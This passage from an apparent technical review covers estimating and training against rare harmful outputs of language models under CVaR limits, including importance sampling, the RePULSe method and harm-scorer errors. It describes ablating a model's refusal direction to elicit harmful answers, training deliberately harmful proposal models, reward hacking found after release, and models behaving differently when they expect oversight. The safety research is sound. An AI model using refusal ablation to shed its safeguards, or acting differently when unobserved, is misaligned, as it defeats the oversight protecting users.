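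A proposal that rarely produces some kinds of failure can give a badly misleading estimate. Suppose one kind of failure accounts for 40% of the one-in-a-million failure rate and another kind accounts for the other 60%. The proposal produces the first kind half the time but the second no more often than the model does. In nearly every test of 1,000 responses, only the first kind appears, and the estimate stays close to 0.4 in a million. About once in 1,700 tests, the second kind also appears, with a weight of 1, and the estimate jumps to about one in a thousand. The average over many tests is correct, but almost every test underestimates the rate while appearing precise.

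Good proposals are harder to find for long responses. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that a response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights, so small differences multiply. If the model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5% higher than the proposal does, the response's weight is about 130.

### Training against a model that produces failures

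Zhao and colleagues use importance sampling for training. Their method, RePULSe, is the one that kept reducing the probability of swear words in the two-token experiment with DistilGPT2 after standard algorithms had stalled. A second language model learns to write low-reward responses, and the main model learns to make those responses less likely. For each prompt $x$, the main model $\pi$ minimises

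$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q^*}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big],\qquad q^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-k\,r(x,y)}.$$

The first term is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, whose reward includes a KL penalty in the larger experiments. The second term lowers the probability of responses from the target distribution $q^*$, which training treats as fixed at each update. The weight $\lambda$ balances the two terms.

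The target favours responses that are both bad and reasonably likely under the current model. With $k=5$, a response that scores 3 points lower than another is weighted about 3.3 million times more heavily, which is enough to offset being a million times rarer. Zhao and colleagues also tried keeping only responses below a fixed reward threshold. If that threshold were the α-quantile of the reward, the target would be exactly the tail that CVaR averages over. The threshold version worked less well in limited tests, possibly because training gets no signal when none of the sampled responses falls below the threshold.

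Nobody can sample from $q^*$ exactly, so a separate proposal model $q$ learns to approximate it. One training step goes as follows:

1. The proposal model writes several responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. Each response gets a weight proportional to $\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-k\,r(x,y)}/q(y\mid x)$, scaled so that the weights for each prompt sum to 1.
3. The proposal model moves towards the responses with large weights.
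4. The main model makes those responses less likely, and also does an ordinary reinforcement learning update on responses of its own.

Step 3 uses a training loss that penalises the proposal for missing parts of the target, because a proposal that repeated one kind of failure would not cover the others.

Using the separate model gives the same average update as reweighting responses drawn from the main model, but the algorithm can estimate that update from a small batch. Either way, the average effect is the same as subtracting $\lambda e^{-k\,r(x,y)}/Z$ from the reward, where $Z$ is the main model's average of $e^{-k\,r}$ for that prompt. If the algorithm drew responses from the main model, bad ones would become rarer as the model improved, and most batches would again contain none.

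This could greatly speed up the removal of rare failures. In the earlier simplified calculation, where every response has its own adjustable number, each further tenfold reduction in a bad response's probability takes ordinary training ten times as long as the previous one. The second term of RePULSe lowers a bad response's number in proportion to its share of the target distribution rather than its share of ordinary samples. While its share of the target distribution stays roughly constant, every tenfold reduction takes about the same amount of training.

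Zhao and colleagues first tried an ordinary reinforcement learning update on the low-reward samples. The update compared these samples with one another and raised the probability of the better ones, so the main model learned to write responses that were bad but not the worst. Lowering the probability of all the low-reward samples avoided this.

### Results on two small models

The main experiments used SmolLM-135M, with 135 million parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with about a billion. The 20,000 training prompts included both ordinary and adversarial ones. Zhao and colleagues counted a response as bad if its reward fell below a threshold, which they set low enough that most responses under it were egregious.

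| | SmolLM-135M | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Threshold for a bad response | −5 | −7 |
| Training runs averaged for each result | 10 | 5 |
| Test responses per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CVaR level measured | 0.0001 | 0.003 |

The experiments compared RePULSe with PPO, a simpler policy gradient, the same policy gradient with extra penalties for low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that samples from the main model. All methods drew the same number of samples in training. Because RePULSe uses half its samples for the proposal model, its main model got half as many updates, from two passes through the prompts instead of four.

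For Llama, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average return (reward minus the KL penalty) and the frequency of bad responses. For SmolLM, it did so only where bad responses were already least frequent. Some trade-off is unavoidable near the end of training because, with a KL penalty, the policy with the highest average return still gives bad responses some probability, and reducing them further lowers the return. The version that sampled from the main model instead of a separate proposal did less well, which suggests that the proposal accounts for much of the gain.

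In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues measure CVaR instead of the frequency of bad responses and get similar results. They use levels of 0.0001 and 0.003, far smaller than the 0.1 or more in the experiments that trained on CVaR directly. Because there are at most five responses per prompt, the tail must combine responses to different prompts. For SmolLM, the tail contains only five responses per training run, so the averages over ten runs are based on about fifty responses.

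Zhao and colleagues chose the CVaR levels so that the tail would contain responses about as bad as those under the thresholds, which suggests failure rates of very roughly one in 10,000 for SmolLM and one in 300 for Llama. At those rates, an ordinary run of four passes would sample around 40 failures for SmolLM and nearly 1,000 for Llama. The experiments therefore show an advantage when failures are rare, but they do not test the case where ordinary training never samples one.

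Zhao and colleagues list two main limits. First, giving the main model half as many updates does little harm only if training is close to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, which slow convergence, RePULSe could beat the alternatives after the same number of passes but fell far behind those given twice as many. The researchers expect it would eventually win with much more computing power. Second, a well-trained model starts with few bad responses, so the proposal model may have little to learn from, and finding every kind of failure is probably harder in a larger model. The proposal model is also deliberately harmful, so a developer who trained a capable one would have to keep it from being stolen or leaked.

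### Low-probability estimation

Developers also need to measure rare failures in models they have finished training. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call this low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes-or-no property, over a precisely specified distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to measure by ordinary sampling. AISI lists developing new methods for Wu and Hilton's benchmark as an open problem.

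They studied transformers with one, two and four layers, and estimated the probability that a model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token. The inputs were random strings of tokens in eight styles, such as Python code or Spanish words, and nothing else was random. They ran each model on 2<sup>32</sup> inputs (about 4.3 billion) to find the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could call the model only 2<sup>16</sup> times (65,536), so ordinary sampling would usually miss the chosen token.

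Two of the methods used importance sampling. One raised the probability of input tokens that, on average, pushed the model towards the target token. The other changed one token at a time in a random walk through the inputs, which let it find tokens that mattered in combination. The first was better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

Another approach, activation extrapolation, estimates the event's probability without having to find an input that triggers it. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs as if they were independent. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

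Wu and Hilton still want to develop such methods, because importance sampling fails if nobody can find a triggering input. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy if the output is treated as random. A developer could also train a model to lower its estimated failure probability. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause failures and trains the model on them. Extrapolation needs no such inputs, so training on its estimates could reduce failures that the search misses.

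Many of the raw estimates were zero, where Wu and Hilton's measure of error is undefined. They therefore rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer testing a real system would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced the measure with one that allows zeros and lets the evaluator choose how heavily to penalise underestimates. They also tried multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into more likely stages. If a tenth of samples reach the first level of a score, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on for five levels, the event has a probability of one in 100,000, but each stage has a probability of one in ten. Splitting was often the most accurate method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, activation extrapolation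 could do better because it tended to overestimate.

### The chance of a harmful answer to one request

Angell and colleagues hold the request fixed and estimate how often the model's own sampling leads to a harmful answer. They build the proposal by altering the model itself:

1. Compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusing.
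2. Partly remove this direction while the model writes, which makes it more willing to answer.
3. Keep the altered model close to the original, by mixing the two models' token probabilities and by switching back to the original after a certain number of tokens.
4. Choose the strength of the alteration, the mixture and the switching point on a tenth of the requests, using the cross-entropy method.
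5. Sample answers from the altered model, have a judge label them, and average the weights of the harmful ones.

After the model switches back, both models give every token the same probability, so the weight depends only on the opening of the answer. This avoids much of the variation that long responses cause.

The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, it could estimate harm probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 5% chance of containing at least one harmful answer. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, in tests with 20 leading but harmless questions for each.

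The comparison is less reliable at the lowest rates. The reference value for each request came from 10,000 ordinary samples. If the true rate of harmful answers is one in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that none of those samples is harmful. Angell and colleagues left out requests with no harmful samples, so the remaining reference values for the rarest harms tend to be too high.

Slight rewording greatly changed the estimates. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million for one request about spreading xenophobia and 28% for one of its paraphrases. An estimate for a single wording is therefore weak evidence of how the model will respond when other users ask the same question.

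Estimating the harm probability of many requests is more informative. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of requests whose harm probability is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests has a harm probability above $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. Angell and colleagues estimated $F$ from 30% of the paraphrases and accurately predicted this chance for the rest. Both groups were paraphrases of the same 309 requests, so this was easier than predicting the chance for requests from real users.

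The method requires access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. Yang and colleagues note that it also needs examples of the failure to build and tune the proposal, and these may be hard to find because the failure is rare. They instead train a copy of the model towards the failure, using a smooth score that rises as the failure becomes more likely. During training they monitor how uneven the sample weights are, and keep the copy closer to the original when a few samples begin to dominate.

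Yang and colleagues tested more than 300 events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion parameters. For events defined by the presence of a token, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation used to train the copy. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 16 of the truth. These estimates are imprecise, but they can distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in a million. In their tests, a method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) that explores outputs through a series of small changes found no events rarer than about one in 100,000.

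Outside evaluators usually cannot see a model's weights. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's responses. It generates prompts from random numbers and uses splitting to move towards prompts that produce worse responses. With as few as 200 evaluations, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often prompts generated from random numbers cause extremely long responses from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts are artificial, and they warn that these probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

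### Checking a limit on CVaR

A developer who sets a limit on CVaR has to show that the model meets it. Suppose harmless responses cost 0, the worst possible response costs 100, and CVaR at α = 0.001 may not exceed 3. After a test of 1,000 responses, all harmless, the failure rate could still be 0.3%, which is more than α, so failures could fill the whole tail and CVaR could be 100. If the failure rate is $p$, setting $\eta=0$ in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula gives an upper bound on CVaR of $100p/\alpha$. To keep this bound within the limit, $p$ must be at most 3 in 100,000, and establishing that takes about 100,000 test responses, all harmless.

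During training the problem recurs at every update. Suppose the model gives a response with a cost of 100 once in 10,000 times, so that its true CVaR is 10. With $\eta$ fixed at 0 and batches of 1,000, nine batches in ten contain no failure. The estimated CVaR is then 0, and the algorithm lowers the penalty on harm. In most of the remaining batches the estimate is 100, and the penalty jumps. The estimates are right on average but almost useless individually. Importance sampling replaces the average excess with a weighted one:

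$$\widehat{F}(\eta)=\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x_i)}{q(y_i\mid x_i)}\,(C_i-\eta)_+,\qquad y_i\sim q(\cdot\mid x_i).$$

If the proposal produces this failure half the time, every batch gives an estimate close to 10, with a typical error of about 0.3.

Methods that estimate only yes-or-no events can supply the same number. When costs are whole-number grades and $\eta$ is a whole number,

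$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\eta)_+\big]=\sum_{j>\eta}\mathbb{P}(C\ge j),$$

so a developer can estimate the probability of each grade or worse separately and add them up. For pooled CVaR, these probabilities must also be averages over the prompts that users send. The method of Angell and colleagues covers the model's sampling for each prompt, but a dangerous prompt that is itself rare requires a search over inputs as well.

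A poor choice of $\eta$ overestimates CVaR, but a proposal that misses a kind of failure usually underestimates it, so a model that exceeds the limit may pass. A method that tends to overestimate CVaR may therefore be better for checking a limit than a more accurate one. The proposal must also be updated as the model changes, because training removes the failures the proposal finds and leaves the ones it misses. RePULSe updates its proposal at every step for a similar reason, but it does not enforce a limit on CVaR.

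To apply the formula to agents, the developer only has to multiply the weights over all the agent's actions in an episode. The probabilities of the environment's responses cancel because they are the same whichever model is acting. But the weights become more uneven as episodes get longer. The proposal is also an agent that deliberately does harm, so the developer can run it only in a simulation.

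## Errors in the harm score and changes in the inputs

Finding rare failures helps only if the scorer rates them as harmful. A guarantee about the tail therefore assumes that the harm score is right for the worst responses. It also assumes that inputs in deployment will be similar to those in training.

### Why scoring errors collect in the tail

A harm score is the true harm plus some error. The highest-scoring responses therefore include both harmful ones and harmless ones with large positive errors. Suppose every response is equally harmless, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average error is zero over all responses, but about 2.1 in the highest-scoring 5% and 3.4 in the highest-scoring 0.1%. Even an unbiased scorer would give this harmless model a high CVaR, which would rise as α shrank.

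False alarms cause a similar problem when scores are yes or no. Suppose a model gives 100,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful. The scorer assigns a cost of 10 to anything it judges harmful and 0 to the rest. It misses 10 harmful responses and wrongly flags 200 harmless ones, so it is right 99.79% of the time. At α = 0.001, the tail contains 100 of the 290 flagged responses, so CVaR is 10, but on average only 31 of those 100 are harmful. If training removed every harmful response, the 200 false alarms would still fill the tail and CVaR would still be 10, although the average cost would fall from 0.029 to 0.02.

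The only way to lower CVaR in this example is to stop writing harmless text that looks harmful. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind describe this problem in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They reduced toxicity by filtering a model's training data, filtering its outputs and steering it with a classifier. People agreed that the models had become less toxic, but after the strongest measures they often disagreed with the remaining high toxicity scores. Some false alarms had trivial causes, such as a length limit that cut a word short and left what looked like an insult. The models also became worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

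Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) measured how much such errors hurt CVaR training in *DORO*. They trained classifiers on COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether people will reoffend. CVaR training was unstable and less accurate than ordinary training until they removed the 1,000 examples that fitted worst. Reversing 20% of the remaining labels then hurt CVaR training badly but ordinary training only slightly.

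Their remedy is to discard the small fraction of each batch with the highest losses and compute CVaR on the rest. On a data set of toxic comments, this raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy to 68.0%, from 63.9% with plain CVaR and 64.6% with ordinary training. This works poorly for rare harm because disasters and scoring errors both produce extreme losses. On a data set of photographs, the best fraction to discard was 0.5%. Discarding the worst 0.5% of GPT-6 Astra's coding tasks would remove every task with a serious flag, since such tasks made up 0.063% of the total. Having people check the tail is safer, and it is feasible when the tail is 100 responses in 100,000.

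Methods that weight runs smoothly, without a cut-off, are also sensitive to errors in the harm score. *TAP* (2026), a training method for agents, gives each run in a group a weight that grows exponentially as its score falls. Suppose six of eight runs score 0, one does real harm and scores −1, and one is harmless but is wrongly scored −3. Ordinary GRPO makes both low-scoring runs less likely. Under TAP's formula and settings, the wrongly scored run gets about 97% of the weight and the harmful run gets less than 2%. Because the harmful run's weight is below an equal share of one eighth, the update makes that run more likely.

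### Harm that the scorer misses

People checking the tail will not find the ten harmful responses that the scorer missed. Those responses have a cost of 0, so they never enter the tail, and training does not directly discourage them.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial safety judge that gives the probability that a response helps someone cause harm. Jev passed 30 of the 267 responses that people had labelled harmful (11.2%) as safe with high confidence, but it never confidently flagged a harmless response as harmful.

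Lee and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B to maximise the average of Jev's scores, and used a second judge to look for harmful responses that Jev had confidently rated harmless. In the main run, these fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts. In most comparisons, however, they became a larger share of the remaining harm, because the harm Jev could detect fell faster. When the same scores were turned into a yes-or-no reward, the missed harm increased by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two runs. Both models still did better than the original on HarmBench, a standard test of harmful compliance, so the benchmark alone would not have revealed the problem.

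These percentages probably overstate the harm. In a sample of responses that the second judge had flagged but Jev had confidently passed, people labelled only 13.3% as harmful, and the two annotators often disagreed. But a stronger judge would not have fixed the misses. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of ten confidently passed responses that people had labelled harmful.

Stronger optimisation can make missed harm much more common. In a toy example from *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026), a system draws $N$ responses, discards those that fail a safety filter and returns the one with the highest learned reward. The filter wrongly passes a rare class of unsafe responses, and the reward model greatly overrates some of them. The share of returned responses that are unsafe rises from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192 draws. Choosing at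 random among the responses that pass the filter keeps this share near the one-draw level.

### Calibrating machine scores against people

One way to allow for misses is to define the tail by human ratings and use the machine score only as a filter. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, do this without retraining the model:

1. Sample several responses to each of many prompts, and have both people and the machine score them.
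2. For each possible cut-off, keep only the responses with machine scores below it. Record the worst human rating among those kept for each prompt, or 0 if none is left, because the model would then decline to answer.
3. Estimate the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the highest cut-off at which this upper estimate, there and at every lower cut-off, stays within the target.

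In deployment, the system samples responses until one scores below the cut-off.

With the margin set for 95% confidence, the CVaR of human ratings stays within the target with at least 95% probability as the number of rated prompts grows. This holds however bad the machine scorer is. If the scorer passes a harmful response, the human rating raises the estimate and lowers the cut-off, so a bad scorer leads to more sampling or more refusals. The proof assumes that ratings vary continuously, but refusals are recorded as 0, which violates this assumption. Chen and colleagues also tested two wider margins that do not rely on a large number of prompts.

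In the experiment, LLaMA 2 7B wrote 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The toxicity classifier Detoxify stood in for human raters, and copies of it retrained on biased data served as the machine scorer. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. Chen and colleagues chose the cut-off on 60% of the prompts and tested it on the rest, for tails of 50%, 25% and 10%. CVaR stayed within the target with all three margins. The narrowest margin came closest to the target and needed the least sampling, and a better machine scorer reduced the sampling further.

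Calibration would need many more ratings if the harm were rare. With 6,000 calibration prompts, a 10% tail contains 600 prompts, but a tail at α = 0.001 contains six, which is too few for the normal approximation behind the narrow margin. Each prompt had up to 32 responses to rate, so even these 6,000 prompts would have required up to 192,000 ratings from real annotators. The method can correct for a kind of missed harm only if that kind of harm occurs among the rated responses.

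### Corrupted human feedback

A learned score can also be wrong because some of the human comparisons behind it are wrong. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* bounds how much these errors can worsen CVaR. In each of $K$ episodes, the learner runs one trajectory, and a person compares it with a fixed reference trajectory. An adversary sees the person's answer and may reverse it in at most $C$ episodes. The true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, with weights the learner must estimate.

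The algorithm gives a comparison less weight if it involves features that the learner still knows little about, since a false answer would do most damage there. It fixes this weight before seeing the answer. It then follows the policy with the highest CVaR under the most favourable rewards that are still plausible. If the transition probabilities are known, its regret is at most about

$$\frac{d}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}}+\frac{dC}{\kappa\alpha},$$

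leaving out logarithmic factors and smaller terms. Here $\kappa$ is a lower bound on how steeply the probability of preferring a trajectory rises with its reward.

The first term is due to learning from honest answers, and the second to the reversed ones. Lowering α from 1 to 0.001 multiplies the first by about 32 and the second by 1,000. The difference comes from the weights in CVaR's dual form, which average 1 over all trajectories but can reach $1/\alpha$ on those in the tail. Errors in the honest answers are spread over many trajectories, while an adversary can concentrate the reversed answers on those with the most weight.

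The second term is larger when $C$ exceeds $\sqrt{\alpha K}$. Over a million episodes, this threshold is 1,000 reversed answers at α = 1 and about 32 at α = 0.001. If a fixed share of the answers is wrong, $C$ grows in proportion to $K$, and the bound no longer implies that the average error shrinks to zero. This is an upper bound for one algorithm, so the actual damage may be smaller.

The experiments used a small two-step problem with α = 0.2, 6,000 episodes and 20 reversed answers. Under four kinds of attack, the learner's average regret was between 2,603 and 2,700, compared with 5,367 to 5,505 for a version that gave every comparison full weight. When the learner also had to estimate the transitions, the ranges were 3,559 to 3,630 and 5,943 to 6,026. A version that ignored corruption sometimes had lower regret, but with 80 reversed answers and known transitions, its range of plausible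 rewards excluded the true reward in every trial. The experiments kept α fixed, so they do not test how quickly the damage grows as α falls.

### Which changes in the inputs CVaR covers

Even a perfect scorer can measure harm only on the inputs it is given. Chen and colleagues' guarantee holds only if new prompts come from the same population as the rated ones. CVaR allows for some change in the inputs. Its dual form shows that CVaR is an upper bound on the average cost after any change that makes no outcome more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before.

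Suppose one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the model answers half of those with a response of cost 10. The average cost is 0.0005. If dangerous requests become a hundred times as common, the average rises to 0.05. CVaR measured before the change at α = 0.01 is also 0.05, so it is just high enough to bound the new average. At α = 0.1 it is 0.005, a tenth of the new average. CVaR therefore bounds the average cost after a hundredfold rise only if α is at most 0.01. Since harm is rare here, a developer could get the same bound by multiplying the original average by 100.

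The bound applies only to the new average. Limiting the worst 1% of responses after a hundredfold rise requires bounding the original CVaR at α = 0.0001, because 0.01 / 100 = 0.0001.

*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) starts from an acceptable average loss and estimates the smallest subpopulation size at which the model stays within that loss even on the worst subpopulation. If that size is 2% of the data, the average loss stays acceptable even when some inputs become up to fifty times as common. The error bound for this estimate grows as the subpopulation shrinks, and the paper conjectures that this difficulty is fundamental.

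The guarantee also depends on how the developer computes CVaR. Liu and colleagues compute it per prompt, so the factor of $1/\alpha$ applies to changes in how the model responds to a given prompt but not to changes in the mix of prompts. In the earlier example, where 10% of prompts always lead to harm, per-prompt CVaR was 0.1 and pooled CVaR was 1. If those prompts become five times as common, average harm rises to 0.5, which exceeds the per-prompt bound of 0.1 but not the pooled bound of 1.

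Small changes in the probability of each step multiply over an agent's run, and the limit of $1/\alpha$ in Chow and colleagues' interpretation of static CVaR applies to the whole run. If every step of a 50-step run becomes 10% more likely, the whole run becomes about 117 times as likely, which exceeds the limit of 100 for $\alpha = 0.01$.

No value of α covers an outcome that had zero probability before the change. For example, an agent that gains access to a payment system can cause harm that was impossible before. If such new outcomes make up a share $\varepsilon$ of runs and none has a harm score above $M$, while the other runs stay within the covered range, the new average is at most $(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha+\varepsilon M$. The developer has to get $\varepsilon$ and $M$ from another source. The estimate of CVaR also omits outcomes that were possible but never appeared in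 the sample, unless the developer estimates their probability in another way. If a model behaves differently when it expects oversight, an objective computed from observed behaviour would not measure how it behaves when it expects none.

### How much inputs change in practice

OpenAI has measured some of these changes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had a new model write the next response. They used the results to predict how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of a form of reward hacking per 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

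Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, especially in how tools behaved. The change in users' conversations accounted for a factor of about 2.5 at most. On these figures, α = 0.4 would cover the change in conversations and α = 0.04 would cover the worst error. But the figures are based on rates for whole categories, and one kind of request can become far more common while the rate for its category barely changes. The data also left out business customers, the API and the coding product Codex.

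The gap is wider when developers train or test on prompts written to provoke harm. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), prompts in public safety benchmarks resemble one another more than three times as closely as they resemble ordinary user traffic. Developers cannot infer anything about deployment from a clean benchmark result without a further assumption connecting the benchmark to deployment. Collecting many dangerous prompts does help with CVaR, though. If they make up a tenth of the training prompts, their share can rise at most tenfold, so α = 0.1 covers any rise in the class as a whole.

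It does not cover every kind of danger within the class. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), the harm categories that each made up less than 5% of the training data together accounted for 14% of training prompts and 38.6% of test prompts. In one set of results, models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of the test prompts in these categories and 16.5% of those in the more common ones.

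### Whether average-reward training does any better

A defender of CVaR can reply, largely correctly, that training on average reward depends on the same two assumptions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the reward model must be accurate on the outputs that optimisation selects, whatever its average error. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs and a flawed score. As training on the average score gets stronger, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The missed harm in Lee and colleagues' experiments also persisted after training on an average.

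The average protects less against changes in the inputs than CVaR with α < 1. It equals CVaR at α = 1, so it gives no protection if any outcome becomes more common.

CVaR is more sensitive than the average to errors in the harm score. If a share $\varepsilon$ of responses receives a score that is too high by $M$, the average rises by $\varepsilon M$, but CVaR can rise by as much as $\varepsilon M/\alpha$. For example, if a false alarm adds 10 to the score of one response in every 100,000, the average rises by 0.0001 and CVaR at $\alpha = 0.001$ rises by up to 0.1. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) proves a bound with the same factor of $1/\alpha$ for losses that can be extremely large.

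Lowering α therefore protects against larger changes in the inputs, but it magnifies scoring errors by the same factor. For example, lowering α from 0.1 to 0.001 covers a thousandfold rise in dangerous requests instead of a tenfold one, but the scorer must then produce a hundredth as many false alarms to keep the same limit on the error in CVaR.

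## Whether language models and agents need added randomness or memory

Suppose a developer has a reliable harm score and wants the most useful model that keeps tail harm within a limit. The theory seems to recommend a model that makes some choices at random and keeps a record of the harm it has done. The argument for building one has four premises:

- The developer wants the highest average reward that a CVaR limit on harm allows.
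- The best policy under such a limit may need to randomise and to remember past harm.
- Language models and agents lack the necessary randomness or memory.
- The developer would want to deploy the best policy.

The earlier examples prove that the best policy under a CVaR constraint can need both randomness and memory. The published experiments that fine-tune language models on CVaR use it as the objective rather than a constraint, and optimising that objective never requires randomness. For a developer who does constrain CVaR, it remains unclear whether language models already have the randomness and memory they need, and whether anyone would want to use the best policy.

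### Sampling as a coin

A language model samples its tokens, so it can already take an action on 30% of runs, as the best policy did in the example with actions a and b. The KL penalty also keeps the best policy random. With a CVaR limit and the threshold $\eta$ fixed, the optimum is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[r(x,y)-\frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\big(C(x,y)-\eta\big)_+\Big]\Big),$$

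where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Every response that the reference policy could give keeps some probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* relies on the same structure for a limit on average cost. There the whole problem reduces to a convex search over $\lambda$ alone, and the method estimates that number from a small calibration set.

The KL penalty also breaks the tie in that example, where a penalty with the threshold fixed at 5 could not single out the 30% mixture. If the reference policy plays a and b equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the single best policy at a penalty weight of about 0.408 plays b 30% of the time.

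Getting the amount of randomness right is harder. With $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.45 would cut the share of b below 1%, and a weight of 0.35 would raise it above 99%. With $\beta=1$, the same error of 0.05 in the weight moves the share only to 21% or 41%, but the stronger penalty keeps the model closer to the reference policy.

An agent that faces the same choice at every step has to choose at random once and remember the result. Křetínský and Meggendorfer define a policy with memory by a starting memory (which may be random), a rule for updating it, and a rule for choosing actions from the state and the memory. A language model's context, the text it can see, serves as this memory, and each sampled token is a random update to it. For example, a model might start a run by writing, with probability 3/4, that it will follow the cautious plan, and the text then records that choice for later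 steps. Even without a stated plan, a model whose first action was a can read that in its history and keep choosing a. This does not show that training would find such a policy.

Developers can remove this randomness by accident. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the token probabilities, and at temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token. A model trained to play b 30% of the time would then always play a, which is safe but lowers the mean reward from 6.2 to 5. More seriously, temperature zero can also break the CVaR limit. At α = 0.1, the best policy under the same limit plays b 60% of the time. At temperature zero it would always play b, and the CVaR of its reward would fall from 2 to 0, below the limit. Even a temperature of 0.5 would raise the share of b to 69% and break the limit, with a CVaR of about 1.5. A CVaR measured at one temperature is therefore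 a poor guide to the CVaR at another. A developer who needs temperature zero could put a random number in the prompt and train the model to act on it.

### When varied prompts can replace the coin

A model that serves many different prompts may not need added randomness. A theorem by Dvoretzky, Wald and Wolfowitz covers a single decision with finitely many possible actions, when the distribution of states is atomless, meaning that no individual state has positive probability. It shows that for any randomised policy, some deterministic policy achieves exactly the same averages on several scores. *On Dvoretzky–Wald–Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2005) extends the theorem to much more general sets of decisions, and *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) extends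 it to discounted processes with many steps.

The deterministic policy assigns each state a fixed action instead of tossing a coin. Suppose every prompt offers the choice between a and b. The developer computes a hash of each prompt, a scrambled number that depends only on the text, and has the model play b when the hash falls in the lowest 30% of its range. Across all traffic, the model then plays b 30% of the time. Pooled CVaR depends only on the combined outcomes of all runs, so the mean is 6.2 and CVaR is 2, as with the coin. The theorem also covers more complicated cases. Once $\eta$ is fixed, the deterministic policy only has to match the average reward and the average excess over the threshold.

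Each real prompt has positive probability, so the match is only approximate. If no prompt makes up more than 0.1% of traffic, the developer can add prompts to the group that gets b until the next one would take it above 30%. The group then covers at least 29.9% of traffic, and the mean is at least 6.196. This method doesn't work for an agent that is started every night with the same instruction, unless the date or the environment varies, because every run would fall in the same group. The many-step version of the theorem also requires atomless transitions, but adding a token to a text has only one possible result. For a language model, it is therefore safer to treat the whole response as one decision and use the single-decision theorem.

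Sorting fails if the limit has to hold for each prompt separately. CVaR is 0 on any prompt where the model always plays b, so a deterministic policy has to play a everywhere and gets a mean of 5. A policy that tosses a coin on each prompt would still get a mean of 6.2.

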